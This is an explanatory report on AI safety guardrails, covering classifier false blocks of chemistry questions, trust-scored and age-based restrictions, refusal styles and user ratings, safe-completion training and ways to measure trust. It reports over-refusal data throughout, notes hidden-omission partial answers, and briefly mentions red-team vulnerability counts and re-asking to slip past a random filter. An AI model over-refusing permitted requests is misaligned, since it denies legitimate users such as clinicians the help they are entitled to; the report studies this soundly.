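The classifiers wrongly blocked chemists much more often than the average user. They wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Among 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused, about nine times the increase of 0.38 percentage points in general traffic.

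Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers did not understand advanced chemistry well enough. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at a fixed catch rate of 20%, the larger ones generally blocked fewer of the harmless questions in both sets. A deployed guardrail would need a far higher catch rate, so the comparison does not show how much a larger classifier would help in deployment.

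*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which has two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which examines the answer together with the question. The system combines the two scores in a weighted average to determine whether to block.

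This helps because a false alarm by the probe uses only a little computing, so under the cost rule its threshold can be very low. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. They paid testers to look for serious vulnerabilities, meaning ways to get detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

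| System | Computing cost of the guardrail (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems refused less than the previous generation and had lower rates of serious vulnerabilities. The system with the probe refused slightly more than the other two but needed far less computing power. It also had the lowest vulnerability rate, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, since the rate rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 and five in 569,000 for the others.

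Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the classifiers require roughly 1% more computation and reduce refusals by 87%. The 87% compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the reduction about 32%. The larger figure may therefore partly reflect differences in thresholds or traffic. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts all refused queries, including any that should have been refused.

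Even the 0.05% rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. An operator whose users are scientists would need to measure the rate on those users' questions.

### Stricter for some topics

An operator can set a different threshold for each topic, and the cost rule supports doing so because the harm from a miss varies so much. The health assistant could use a low threshold for questions about poisons and a high one for questions about rashes. Anthropic's classifiers also treat topics differently, covering only weapons and leaving other subjects to the model's own training. An application that uses HaloGuard can also vary its response by topic, for example by blocking one category of harm and sending another to a human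 reviewer.

However, the false blocks fall on people who work or study in the strict topics, as the GPQA result shows. These people, such as toxicologists and emergency nurses, often have the best reasons to ask. The operator also needs a classifier that can recognise the topic, and if it picks the wrong one, the system applies the wrong threshold. Some questions fit more than one topic. For example, a question about how many tablets a toddler can survive belongs to both poisons and child health.

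### Looser for verified users

Verifying who is asking could help the toxicologist. A question about lethal doses is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a hospital's poisons unit, so the operator can answer it without changing how it weighs the harms of answering and refusing. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, propose a system that scores how far it should trust each user, as opposed to how far each user trusts it. When a request breaks the safety rules, the guardrail still answers if the user's score reaches a threshold, which is higher for more sensitive questions. Their example is a police officer who needs information about criminal methods.

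The score combines what outside authorities confirm about the person, such as a job title, with the person's history on the system. For the history, the system counts safe and unsafe messages, gives recent ones more weight and penalises unsafe ones more heavily. Leaving out the parts for time and consistency, the history score is

(safe + 1) / (safe + n × unsafe + 2)

where n is the extra weight on unsafe messages. With n set to 3, ten safe messages give a score of 0.92, and eight safe and two unsafe ones give 0.56.

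This calculation could penalise the people it is meant to help. If a classifier wrongly marks two of a toxicologist's questions as unsafe, her score falls and the guardrail blocks more of her later questions. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving full weight to the verdict of a top-ranked authority. However, a verified person who turns malicious, or someone who has stolen a login, can then keep access despite sending suspicious messages.

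Verification also means collecting personal information. Hu and colleagues suggest using attributes such as social reputation and family background, which would give people different access to information for reasons that have little to do with their requests. Students, carers and independent researchers would often have no authority to vouch for them. Verification therefore works best when added to a default that already serves most people acceptably. If it is the only way past a very strict guardrail, the people wrongly blocked will be those without credentials.

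### Stricter for teenagers

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules for teenagers who use ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), ChatGPT will give narrower answers about weapons and security systems to users OpenAI classifies as teens, even in chats that seem harmless. The company expected to start introducing the changes within weeks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the restriction covers practical information, and the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* adds that it applies even to accounts with no sign of violent intent.

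Other parts of the announcement apply to all ages. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. It will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

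The rule for teenagers applies no matter how suspicious a request looks. This makes sense if a miss is worse when the user is a minor, or if teenagers lose little when they can't get practical details about weapons. Both are plausible for most teenagers. A broad rule also avoids judging a teenager's intent from a few messages, which is easy to get wrong.

The rule will still block some legitimate questions that a judgement of intent might have allowed. A 17-year-old who hunts with her parents may want to know how to store a rifle, and another may have found a loaded gun at a friend's house. Leaving practical details out of the answer could make either situation more dangerous, unless OpenAI makes exceptions for safety advice.

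Mistakes about age add to the problem. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a system recognises 90 of them but also classifies 5% of the 900 adults as teenagers, it would restrict 135 people, 45 of them adults, and leave ten teenagers with adult access. Letting adults prove their age would help those 45, but it would mean collecting more personal data. Constantin reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful here, it would have to include how many harmless questions the rule blocked as well as how many dangerous ones.

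### Settings that developers choose

Some AI providers leave part of the decision to the developers who build on their models. Google offers three blocking levels for Gemini, each in effect a different trade-off, and Amazon lets developers choose what happens after a detection. Developers know more than the provider about their users and the likely harms. For example, a children's game could reasonably use much stricter settings than a tool for poison centres built on the same model.

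A developer can't tell from the names of the settings how many harmless requests each one would block in their own traffic. With Amazon's record-only option, the health assistant's operator could find out by having clinicians label a sample of one week's detections before switching on blocking.

Google's scores don't measure severity, which is a factor in the cost rule. Loosening the filter also doesn't stop the model itself from refusing requests. Developers have commercial interests, so a provider that worries about harm to third parties has a reason to set some limits that developers can't change.

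A developer with several guardrails must also decide which ones to use. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic estimated how often each one should be active. Their guardrails were instructions in GPT-4o's system prompt. They asked the model to judge the quality of résumés and predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each instruction began with an activation probability centred on 50%. The method tried different mixtures and raised the probability of those that brought the model's overall distribution of answers closer to the distribution of expert labels or real outcomes. The most successful version then included each instruction at random in each case, according to its estimated probability.

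The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate and has a maximum of 1. For résumés, the score rose from 0.65 without guardrails to 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the best fixed combination. For reoffending, it rose from 0.62 to 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the best fixed combination. Instructions that worked well alone sometimes brought no further improvement when combined, so testing guardrails one at a time can mislead a developer.

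These are modest gains on two prediction tasks, and the method has problems as a way to set strictness. The researchers included a deliberately wrong instruction, that better applicants have less experience, and the method still gave it a 35% chance of being used. In the reoffending task, the method also gave lower scores to the instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender and ethnicity because they did not bring the answers closer to the recorded outcomes. A developer may want to keep such instructions for fairness even if they lower the score. Das Antar and colleagues did not test the effects on separate groups of people.

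Coin tosses would be especially unsuitable for a filter against harmful requests, because a user could repeat a blocked question until the filter was off. A developer could instead use the estimates before launch to remove redundant or counterproductive instructions, then apply the rest every time.

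## Deciding what the user receives when a request is blocked

At any useful threshold, a guardrail will block some harmless requests, and the operator has to decide what those users receive. Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom asks the health assistant, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The question is harmless, but it resembles a question about making poisonous gas. The assistant could respond in any of these ways, listed roughly from most to least restrictive:

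| Form | Sample response |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't answer that, because some combinations produce poisonous gas and people could misuse the information." |
| Redirection | "I can't discuss combinations, but I can explain how to store cleaning products safely." |
| Partial compliance | "Some cleaning products give off dangerous gases when combined. Follow the label and keep a window open." |
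| Fallback | A less capable model answers: "Don't mix bleach with ammonia." |
| Full compliance | "Never mix bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar, because the mixtures give off poisonous gases. If you already have, leave the room and get fresh air." |

A fallback has no fixed place in this order because the result depends on how much the weaker model knows. The partial answer, though cautious, can still be unsafe because it leaves out that bleach and vinegar are dangerous together, which this user may need to know.

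A fixed refusal message is easier to build than a partial answer or a redirection that fits the question. A classifier can trigger the fixed message with almost no extra work, and the operator knows exactly what users will read. The other two require a model to write new text, which could itself contain something harmful.

### How users rate each form

Zheng and colleagues compared all of these forms except fallback. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two neutrally worded questions, and were assigned a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For example, a participant might ask how to make a fire without matches, either as a camper or as a criminal who wanted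 to destroy evidence. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance.

One group of participants received full answers to their harmless questions and some form of refusal to their malicious ones. The other group received the reverse. Everyone saw each of the four refusal strategies once, and the researchers rotated which chatbot used which strategy. Participants rated each response on 7-point scales immediately after reading it, which produced ratings of 3,840 responses. The coefficients in the paper imply these averages:

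| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

On every measure, partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, while a bare refusal lowered it by 3.45. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but raised satisfaction by only 0.77 points. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also found that explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals only from 1.23 to 1.91.

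Motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings. The best predictor was how well the response matched the participant's expectations. This may not mean much, because participants rated that match and their satisfaction at the same time, and someone who dislikes a response will probably mark it down on both.

Zheng and colleagues also report that refusals bothered participants more when their motive was malicious, but their regression can't show this. They tried to separate the effects of the motive, the response and whether the guardrail had made the right decision, but in this design the motive and the response completely determine whether the decision was right. Adding the coefficients back together gives the average satisfaction for each combination of motive and response. By these averages, participants with malicious motives were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a bare refusal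 than those with harmless motives, and the two groups were almost equally satisfied with partial compliance.

The study has other limits. Participants read one pre-written response to each question and could not follow up. They were playing a role, so a refusal had no real consequences for them. A parent with a sick child might react far more strongly. Each participant saw only four refusals, too few to show how people react to being refused repeatedly over weeks. The sample was entirely American, and people elsewhere may see refusals differently.

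### Why preference cannot decide the policy

The policy can't be based on satisfaction alone, because participants with a malicious motive also preferred full answers. Their average satisfaction was about 5.4 for full compliance, 4.1 for partial compliance and 2.4 for a bare refusal. They rated the full answers as more ethically appropriate than the refusals.

The study's malicious requests were mild. For example, a participant might ask about the benefits of a balanced diet in order to write a misleading advertisement. The researchers had also screened every response for harmful content. A full answer gave such a person little help that a library would not, so it was reasonable to prefer one. However, this means the study did not test how people feel about partial answers to truly dangerous requests.

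User preferences can still guide how the assistant responds once the operator has decided what it must not reveal. If the health assistant must not give the lethal dose of a drug, it can withhold the figure in several ways, and the operator can choose the one users find least frustrating. People harmed when the guardrail fails to block a harmful request had no say in the user ratings, so the operator has to consider their interests earlier, when deciding what to withhold.

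### How users vote on refusals

Ratings from people playing a role may not match what real users want. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and choose the better response. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier to identify ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers in the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test sample. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morals, while a technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. A disclaimer mentions either kind of concern but still attempts an answer.

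| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Some of these responses were compared with other refusals. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27%, so their overall win rate of 38% comes partly from wins over refusals.

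Pasch suggests that users may resent ethical refusals more because they feel judged, whereas a technical refusal only states a limitation, but the votes don't record anyone's reasons. The difference may also arise because the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. A model without internet access can't give a live gold price, for example, so when one model refused on technical grounds, the competing model would often have had little to offer either.

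Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. About 70% of ethical refusals were to unflagged prompts, such as requests for edgy jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Longer refusals and those closer in meaning to the prompt also did better. This fits with users wanting a reason or an alternative, although length is only a rough sign that a refusal includes either.

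These votes probably exaggerate how much a refusal bothers people in ordinary use. Arena voters could see another model's answer next to the refusal, so they often knew what they had missed. A user of the health assistant would see only the refusal. The votes also don't show whether someone would stop using the system, as Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW*.

### Partial answers that look complete

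The partial compliance that participants liked in Zheng and colleagues' study hides that anything is missing. The researchers defined it as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", and told GPT-4o not to say it was refusing any part of the request. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons. They could not see what was missing, so they were rating how open the response looked.

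Someone who thinks an answer is complete has no reason to look further. The person cleaning the bathroom might read that some products give off dangerous gases, assume that the assistant would have mentioned vinegar if it mattered, and pour it on the bleach. They would trust the answer more than it deserves, and because they would also rate it highly, the operator would not see the problem.

There is a case for hiding the omission. People often give each other vague answers to avoid an awkward refusal, and these answers need not contain anything false. A pharmacist who suspects a customer might speak in generalities rather than accuse them. Telling a malicious user that a detail is missing could also reveal what to look for next.

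That case is weaker for an assistant with thousands of users. The pharmacist has a particular reason to suspect one customer, while the assistant would be vague with everyone whose question resembled a dangerous one, most of whom would be harmless. The assistant can also say that it has withheld something without revealing much. If it says "I've left out specific amounts", the parent knows to call a poison centre, and a poisoner would already have known that amounts mattered.

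Telling users that something has been withheld may not reduce their satisfaction much. In Pasch's data, answers with an ethical disclaimer did far better than refusals, even though users could see the reservation. However, many of those answers may have contained everything the user wanted. Neither Pasch nor Zheng and colleagues compared the same partial answer with and without a notice that something was missing, which is the test an operator would need.

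### Why models seldom give partial answers

Zheng and colleagues also checked how often models use partial compliance on their own. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 45 questions that looked harmless and 440 that looked harmful but could be harmless in context. They presented each question without a motive, with a harmless one and with a malicious one. The GPT-4 models gave bare refusals most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. When the motive was malicious, models used partial compliance less than any other refusal strategy.

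Training may be part of the reason. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training so that the model learns to write higher-scoring ones. The researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five types of response. These six often ranked partial compliance below the other refusal strategies, and several gave bare refusals the top score when the motive was malicious. They also disagreed with each other; two of the reward models ranked full compliance first for the harmful-looking questions, whatever the motive.

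This gap between reward models and users may be partly justified, since a good judge should mark down a deliberately vague answer. But AI judges seem to favour refusals more generally. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that they rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, with no such difference for technical refusals. An operator who used only an AI judge to choose the wording of refusals could choose messages that users dislike.

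### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed what its training rewards when it introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier method taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made the model sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full when a request for the electrical details of a firework igniter read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

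Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers and receives a reward for each:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while general guidance that scores 0.6 and 1 would get a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

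The formula allows a gain in helpfulness to outweigh a loss in safety. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.72, more than the perfectly safe answer's 0.6. How much borderline detail the model learns to give therefore depends on how severely the safety scorer penalizes small violations.

OpenAI's definition of indirect helpfulness includes useful alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". The method can therefore reward openness, which Zheng and colleagues' partial compliance lacks. GPT-5 began its response to the firework request by listing the details it would not give. It then pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

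OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing accordingly. Whether the model should answer now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the request seeks instructions. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

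OpenAI built two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and used another model to grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though it failed slightly more often on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a 4-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a response with safety advice 2.

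Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grader. They compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, and judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. The reviewers had not sent the requests themselves, so these results don't show whether the people who did would have trusted the model more.

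OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI has kept using safe completions in later models. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it credits them for the faster GPT-5 model's improvement over GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed the title of the main safety section from "Disallowed Content", which it had used for GPT-5.6, to "Safe Completions", and renamed the measure from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate". The new measure still checks only that the model's responses and actions don't break the rules, so a bare refusal would pass.

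A high safe completion rate doesn't show that users receive anything useful, and OpenAI measures over-refusal separately. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, is more helpful on legitimate ones, and adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. But it also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

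Other researchers keep the decision to refuse unchanged and improve only the refusal the user receives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives as it writes a refusal. This suits an operator who is satisfied with what the guardrail blocks but not with how the refusals read. It would not help the person cleaning the bathroom, whose question should not have been refused.

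### Suggesting a question the system can answer

A refusal can also show the user what to ask instead. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that does this while answering questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The assistant refuses to recommend courses or give personal advice. In a test with 30 queries, it refused 86% of the unsafe ones and answered 93% of the harmless ones. But strict rules can block a legitimate policy question because it contains the wrong word, and the student may not know which word caused the refusal.

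When the assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it picks out the relevant keywords and searches the university's policies for them. If it finds a match, it writes alternative questions it is allowed to answer, which the student can click to send. A student who asked which biology course to take might see "Which biology courses count towards my degree?" The extra step takes about 150 milliseconds.

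This gives users much more guidance than Google's "Please modify your input and retry". It also reveals little, since the assistant would have answered the suggested questions anyway. If the health assistant blocked the parent's question about toxic doses, it could suggest "What should I do if my child has swallowed paracetamol?" The operator should first check that the guardrail allows the suggested question, because a second refusal would be worse than no suggestion. Torkian and Zhou have not yet tested whether students click on the suggestions or find them helpful.

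### Matching the response to the situation

No single response suits every blocked request. The responses suggested below are based on evidence about user preferences and on judgements about risk and honesty, and operators should test them on their own users.

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wording sounds alarming, but a full answer carries little risk | Full compliance | Withholding anything would be a false block. |
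| The topic has legitimate uses, but some details could enable serious harm | Partial compliance that openly states what kind of detail is missing | Users get most of the benefit and know to look elsewhere for the rest. |
| The classifier is unsure, and a weaker model knows too little to be dangerous | Fallback, with a notice that a different model answered | The user gets some help and can judge how far to rely on it. |
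| Someone may be in immediate danger | Redirection to emergency help, with any safe first-aid advice | Delay could do more harm than anything in the answer. |
| The question is outside the system's scope, or one word triggered the guardrail | Refusal with reasons and suggested questions | The user can reach an answer without guessing what went wrong. |
| The user states an intention to harm someone | Refusal with a brief, general reason | Even general information could help, and a detailed reason could help the user get round the rule. |
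| An automated attack is sending many versions of a harmful request | Bare refusal | Each explanation could improve the next attempt, and there is no honest user to inform. |

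## Measuring how refusals change trust and reliance

A user can give a refusal the lowest possible rating and still trust the assistant's next answer. The ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected for different refusal strategies therefore don't measure how much a guardrail reduces trust. To find out, an operator has to measure how much users trust the system as a whole and what they do after a refusal.

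### Four ways to measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had people rate an AI system on 12 adjectives, including "friendly", "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful", and say whether they intended to use it in future. Such scales are easy to use, but they tend to capture a general impression. Answers to the 13 items were so consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum) that their average can't separate trust from liking.

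Asking people about trust can also change it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of ChatGPT users reported that hallucinations had not affected their trust, 20% that they had lost a little and 31% that they had lost a lot. Some of the 31% seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. The trust people report also depends on what use they have in mind. One participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the information had to be right.

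Whether people act on advice is easier to observe than an attitude. A tester writes down an estimate, reads the assistant's answer and then gives a final estimate:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A tester expects a sprained ankle to heal in 10 days, reads "20 days" and changes the estimate to 15. The tester has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. If testers who have just met a false block give later answers less weight than other testers do, the block has reduced their reliance. The weight doesn't show whether a tester should have followed the advice.

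Operators can see in their logs who keeps using a system, but this data is hard to interpret. People whose questions are blocked ask different questions from other users, so they may leave for reasons unrelated to the block. For low-risk borderline questions, the operator could block a random half and answer the rest, then compare how many people in each group return within a month. Even then, some people will return only because they have no alternative.

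To find out whether trust is calibrated, the operator has to compare it with the system's accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate, from 0 to 10, their trust in ten correct answers and ten false ones. Ana gives each correct answer 8 and each false one 4, while Ben gives every answer 6. Both average 6, but Ana trusts the false answers 4 points less than the correct ones, which gives her some protection against them that Ben lacks. Calculating this difference requires knowing which answers are correct, so the method works in tests but rarely on live traffic.

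A survey can detect a loss of trust that doesn't appear in usage logs. For example, a pharmacist might use a health assistant that her employer has built into its software. If it refused two of her requests in a week, she might rate it as less trustworthy and check every answer against a reference book, but still open it 30 times a day.

### How many blocks one user meets

Someone who sends 600 harmless requests a month, or about 20 a day, would have about six wrongly blocked if the system blocked 1% of harmless requests, and about 1.2 if it blocked 0.2%. If blocks fell at random, about one such user in 400 would get through a month without any at the 1% rate, compared with about 30% at the 0.2% rate.

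In practice, blocks fall mostly on people whose work lies near the boundary. In the earlier example of borderline requests, the guardrail blocked 40% of borderline requests and 0.05% of other harmless ones, for an overall rate of 0.85%. The number of blocks would then vary enormously between people who send 600 harmless requests a month:

| User | Borderline requests a month | False blocks a month |
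|---|---|---|
| Someone who never asks borderline questions | 0 | 0.3 |
| Someone with the average mix of questions | 12 | 5.1 |
| A nurse in a poisons unit | 300 | 120 |

Few users get the average of five false blocks a month. Someone who never asks a borderline question gets one about every three months, while the nurse gets four a day. A survey of 1,000 random users might not include any poisons nurses, so the operator should survey people in the affected occupations separately. It should also try to reach people who have stopped using the assistant. If the nurse gives up on it, her 120 blocks a month disappear from the logs, and the assistant appears to have improved because the overall false-block rate falls.

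### Rare and frequent refusals

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people react differently to rare and frequent refusals. In February 2026 they recruited 599 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned each to one of five versions of a question-answering system. Everyone saw responses to 18 general questions, such as "Should you wash chicken before cooking it?" GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance.

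One of the five versions never refused and gave nine true and nine false answers. Two versions refused twice and gave eight of each, and two refused four times and gave seven of each. In each pair, one version said only that it was unable to answer, while the other also gave a reason, either too little information or conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and rated the whole system at the end. The estimated averages were:

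| Version | Satisfaction with true answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with refusals | Overall rating of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 |
| Two refusals | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Four refusals | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

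Participants preferred false answers to refusals in every version that refused, although they rated the false answers 0.75 to 0.92 points less accurate than the true ones. They still rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so the preference doesn't show that they knowingly chose falsehoods. Many probably thought the answers were at least partly right. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings like these could learn to guess in cases where it should decline.

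Giving a reason clearly helped only when refusals were rare. With frequent refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. People may lose patience with repeated excuses, but the wording could also explain the result, because participants who received four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. More specific reasons might have worked better. In an exploratory questionnaire afterwards, people who had received reasons viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, with no sign that this depended on the number of refusals.

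Refusing some questions did not make the system's true answers seem more credible to participants. They rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 when the system never refused and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants were right not to give the system credit for refusing, because the versions that refused were no more accurate than the one that didn't. Half of the answers were false in every version, and the researchers had spread the refusals evenly across the questions. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people would notice if caution did make a system more reliable.

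The overall ratings barely changed either. The version without refusals scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals may have lowered the ratings by up to about a quarter of a point, far less than the drop in satisfaction with individual responses. One likely reason is that at least 14 of the 18 responses were still answers, and people liked those as much as before.

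Behind this average, ratings differed with participants' need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty that was measured with six questions. Participants one standard deviation above the average need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Those one standard deviation below rated it 0.24 points lower, but this difference could be due to chance. People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. An operator who removed refusals to please them would expose them to more false answers, which they are less likely to spot.

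These results are hard to apply to guardrails, mainly because the refusals expressed a lack of knowledge rather than a safety rule. "I'm unable to answer that question" doesn't imply that the user might be dangerous or that the system is withholding an answer. In the votes Pasch analysed, ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. Users whose harmless questions are refused on safety grounds may therefore lose more trust than these participants did.

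Participants also had no stake in the questions and couldn't rephrase them, and the session took about 17 minutes. Half of the answers were false, far more than a good assistant would give, so in ordinary use a refusal would more often replace a correct answer. The refusal rates of 11% and 22% were much higher than most users of the health assistant would see. The poisons nurse, who is wrongly blocked on 20% of her requests, is closest to the participants who saw four refusals.

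### Lessons from research on alarms

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people respond to alarms that are sometimes wrong. They distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which here has the narrower meaning of taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), and misses should reduce only reliance.

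Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. They had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. One group had no alarm. Of the other three groups, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 failures in 80 trials. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

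Students whose alarm gave false alarms went along with only 35% of them. While the alarm was silent, they also steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they were checking the gauge themselves. They didn't need to check, because their alarm never missed a failure. They were also less accurate at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. Misses, by contrast, seemed to affect only how much students relied on the alarm's silence.

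Each group had only eight students, and each faulty alarm made only one kind of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested a system that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each image, a red cue meant that it probably contained a 3, and a green cue meant that it probably didn't. Students also did some rounds without cues. For each condition, the researchers calculated how much evidence a student needed before reporting a 3:

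c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of images with a 3 in which the student reported one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a 3 in which the student reported one anyway. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means that the student reports a 3 more readily. The two behaviours are then:

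Compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

Reliance on silence = c after a green cue − c without cues

A value of zero means the cue made no difference. The rounds without cues provide a baseline, because a student who reports a 3 after a red cue might have reported it anyway. An operator testing whether people follow the health assistant's advice needs the same kind of baseline.

Students complied with the red cues about as often when the green cues became less accurate. However, when the red cues were right only 75% of the time, students also ignored the green cues, which were right 90% of the time. When the red cues were right 95% of the time, students used both. Every group would have done better by always obeying the cues, so students trusted the system too little.

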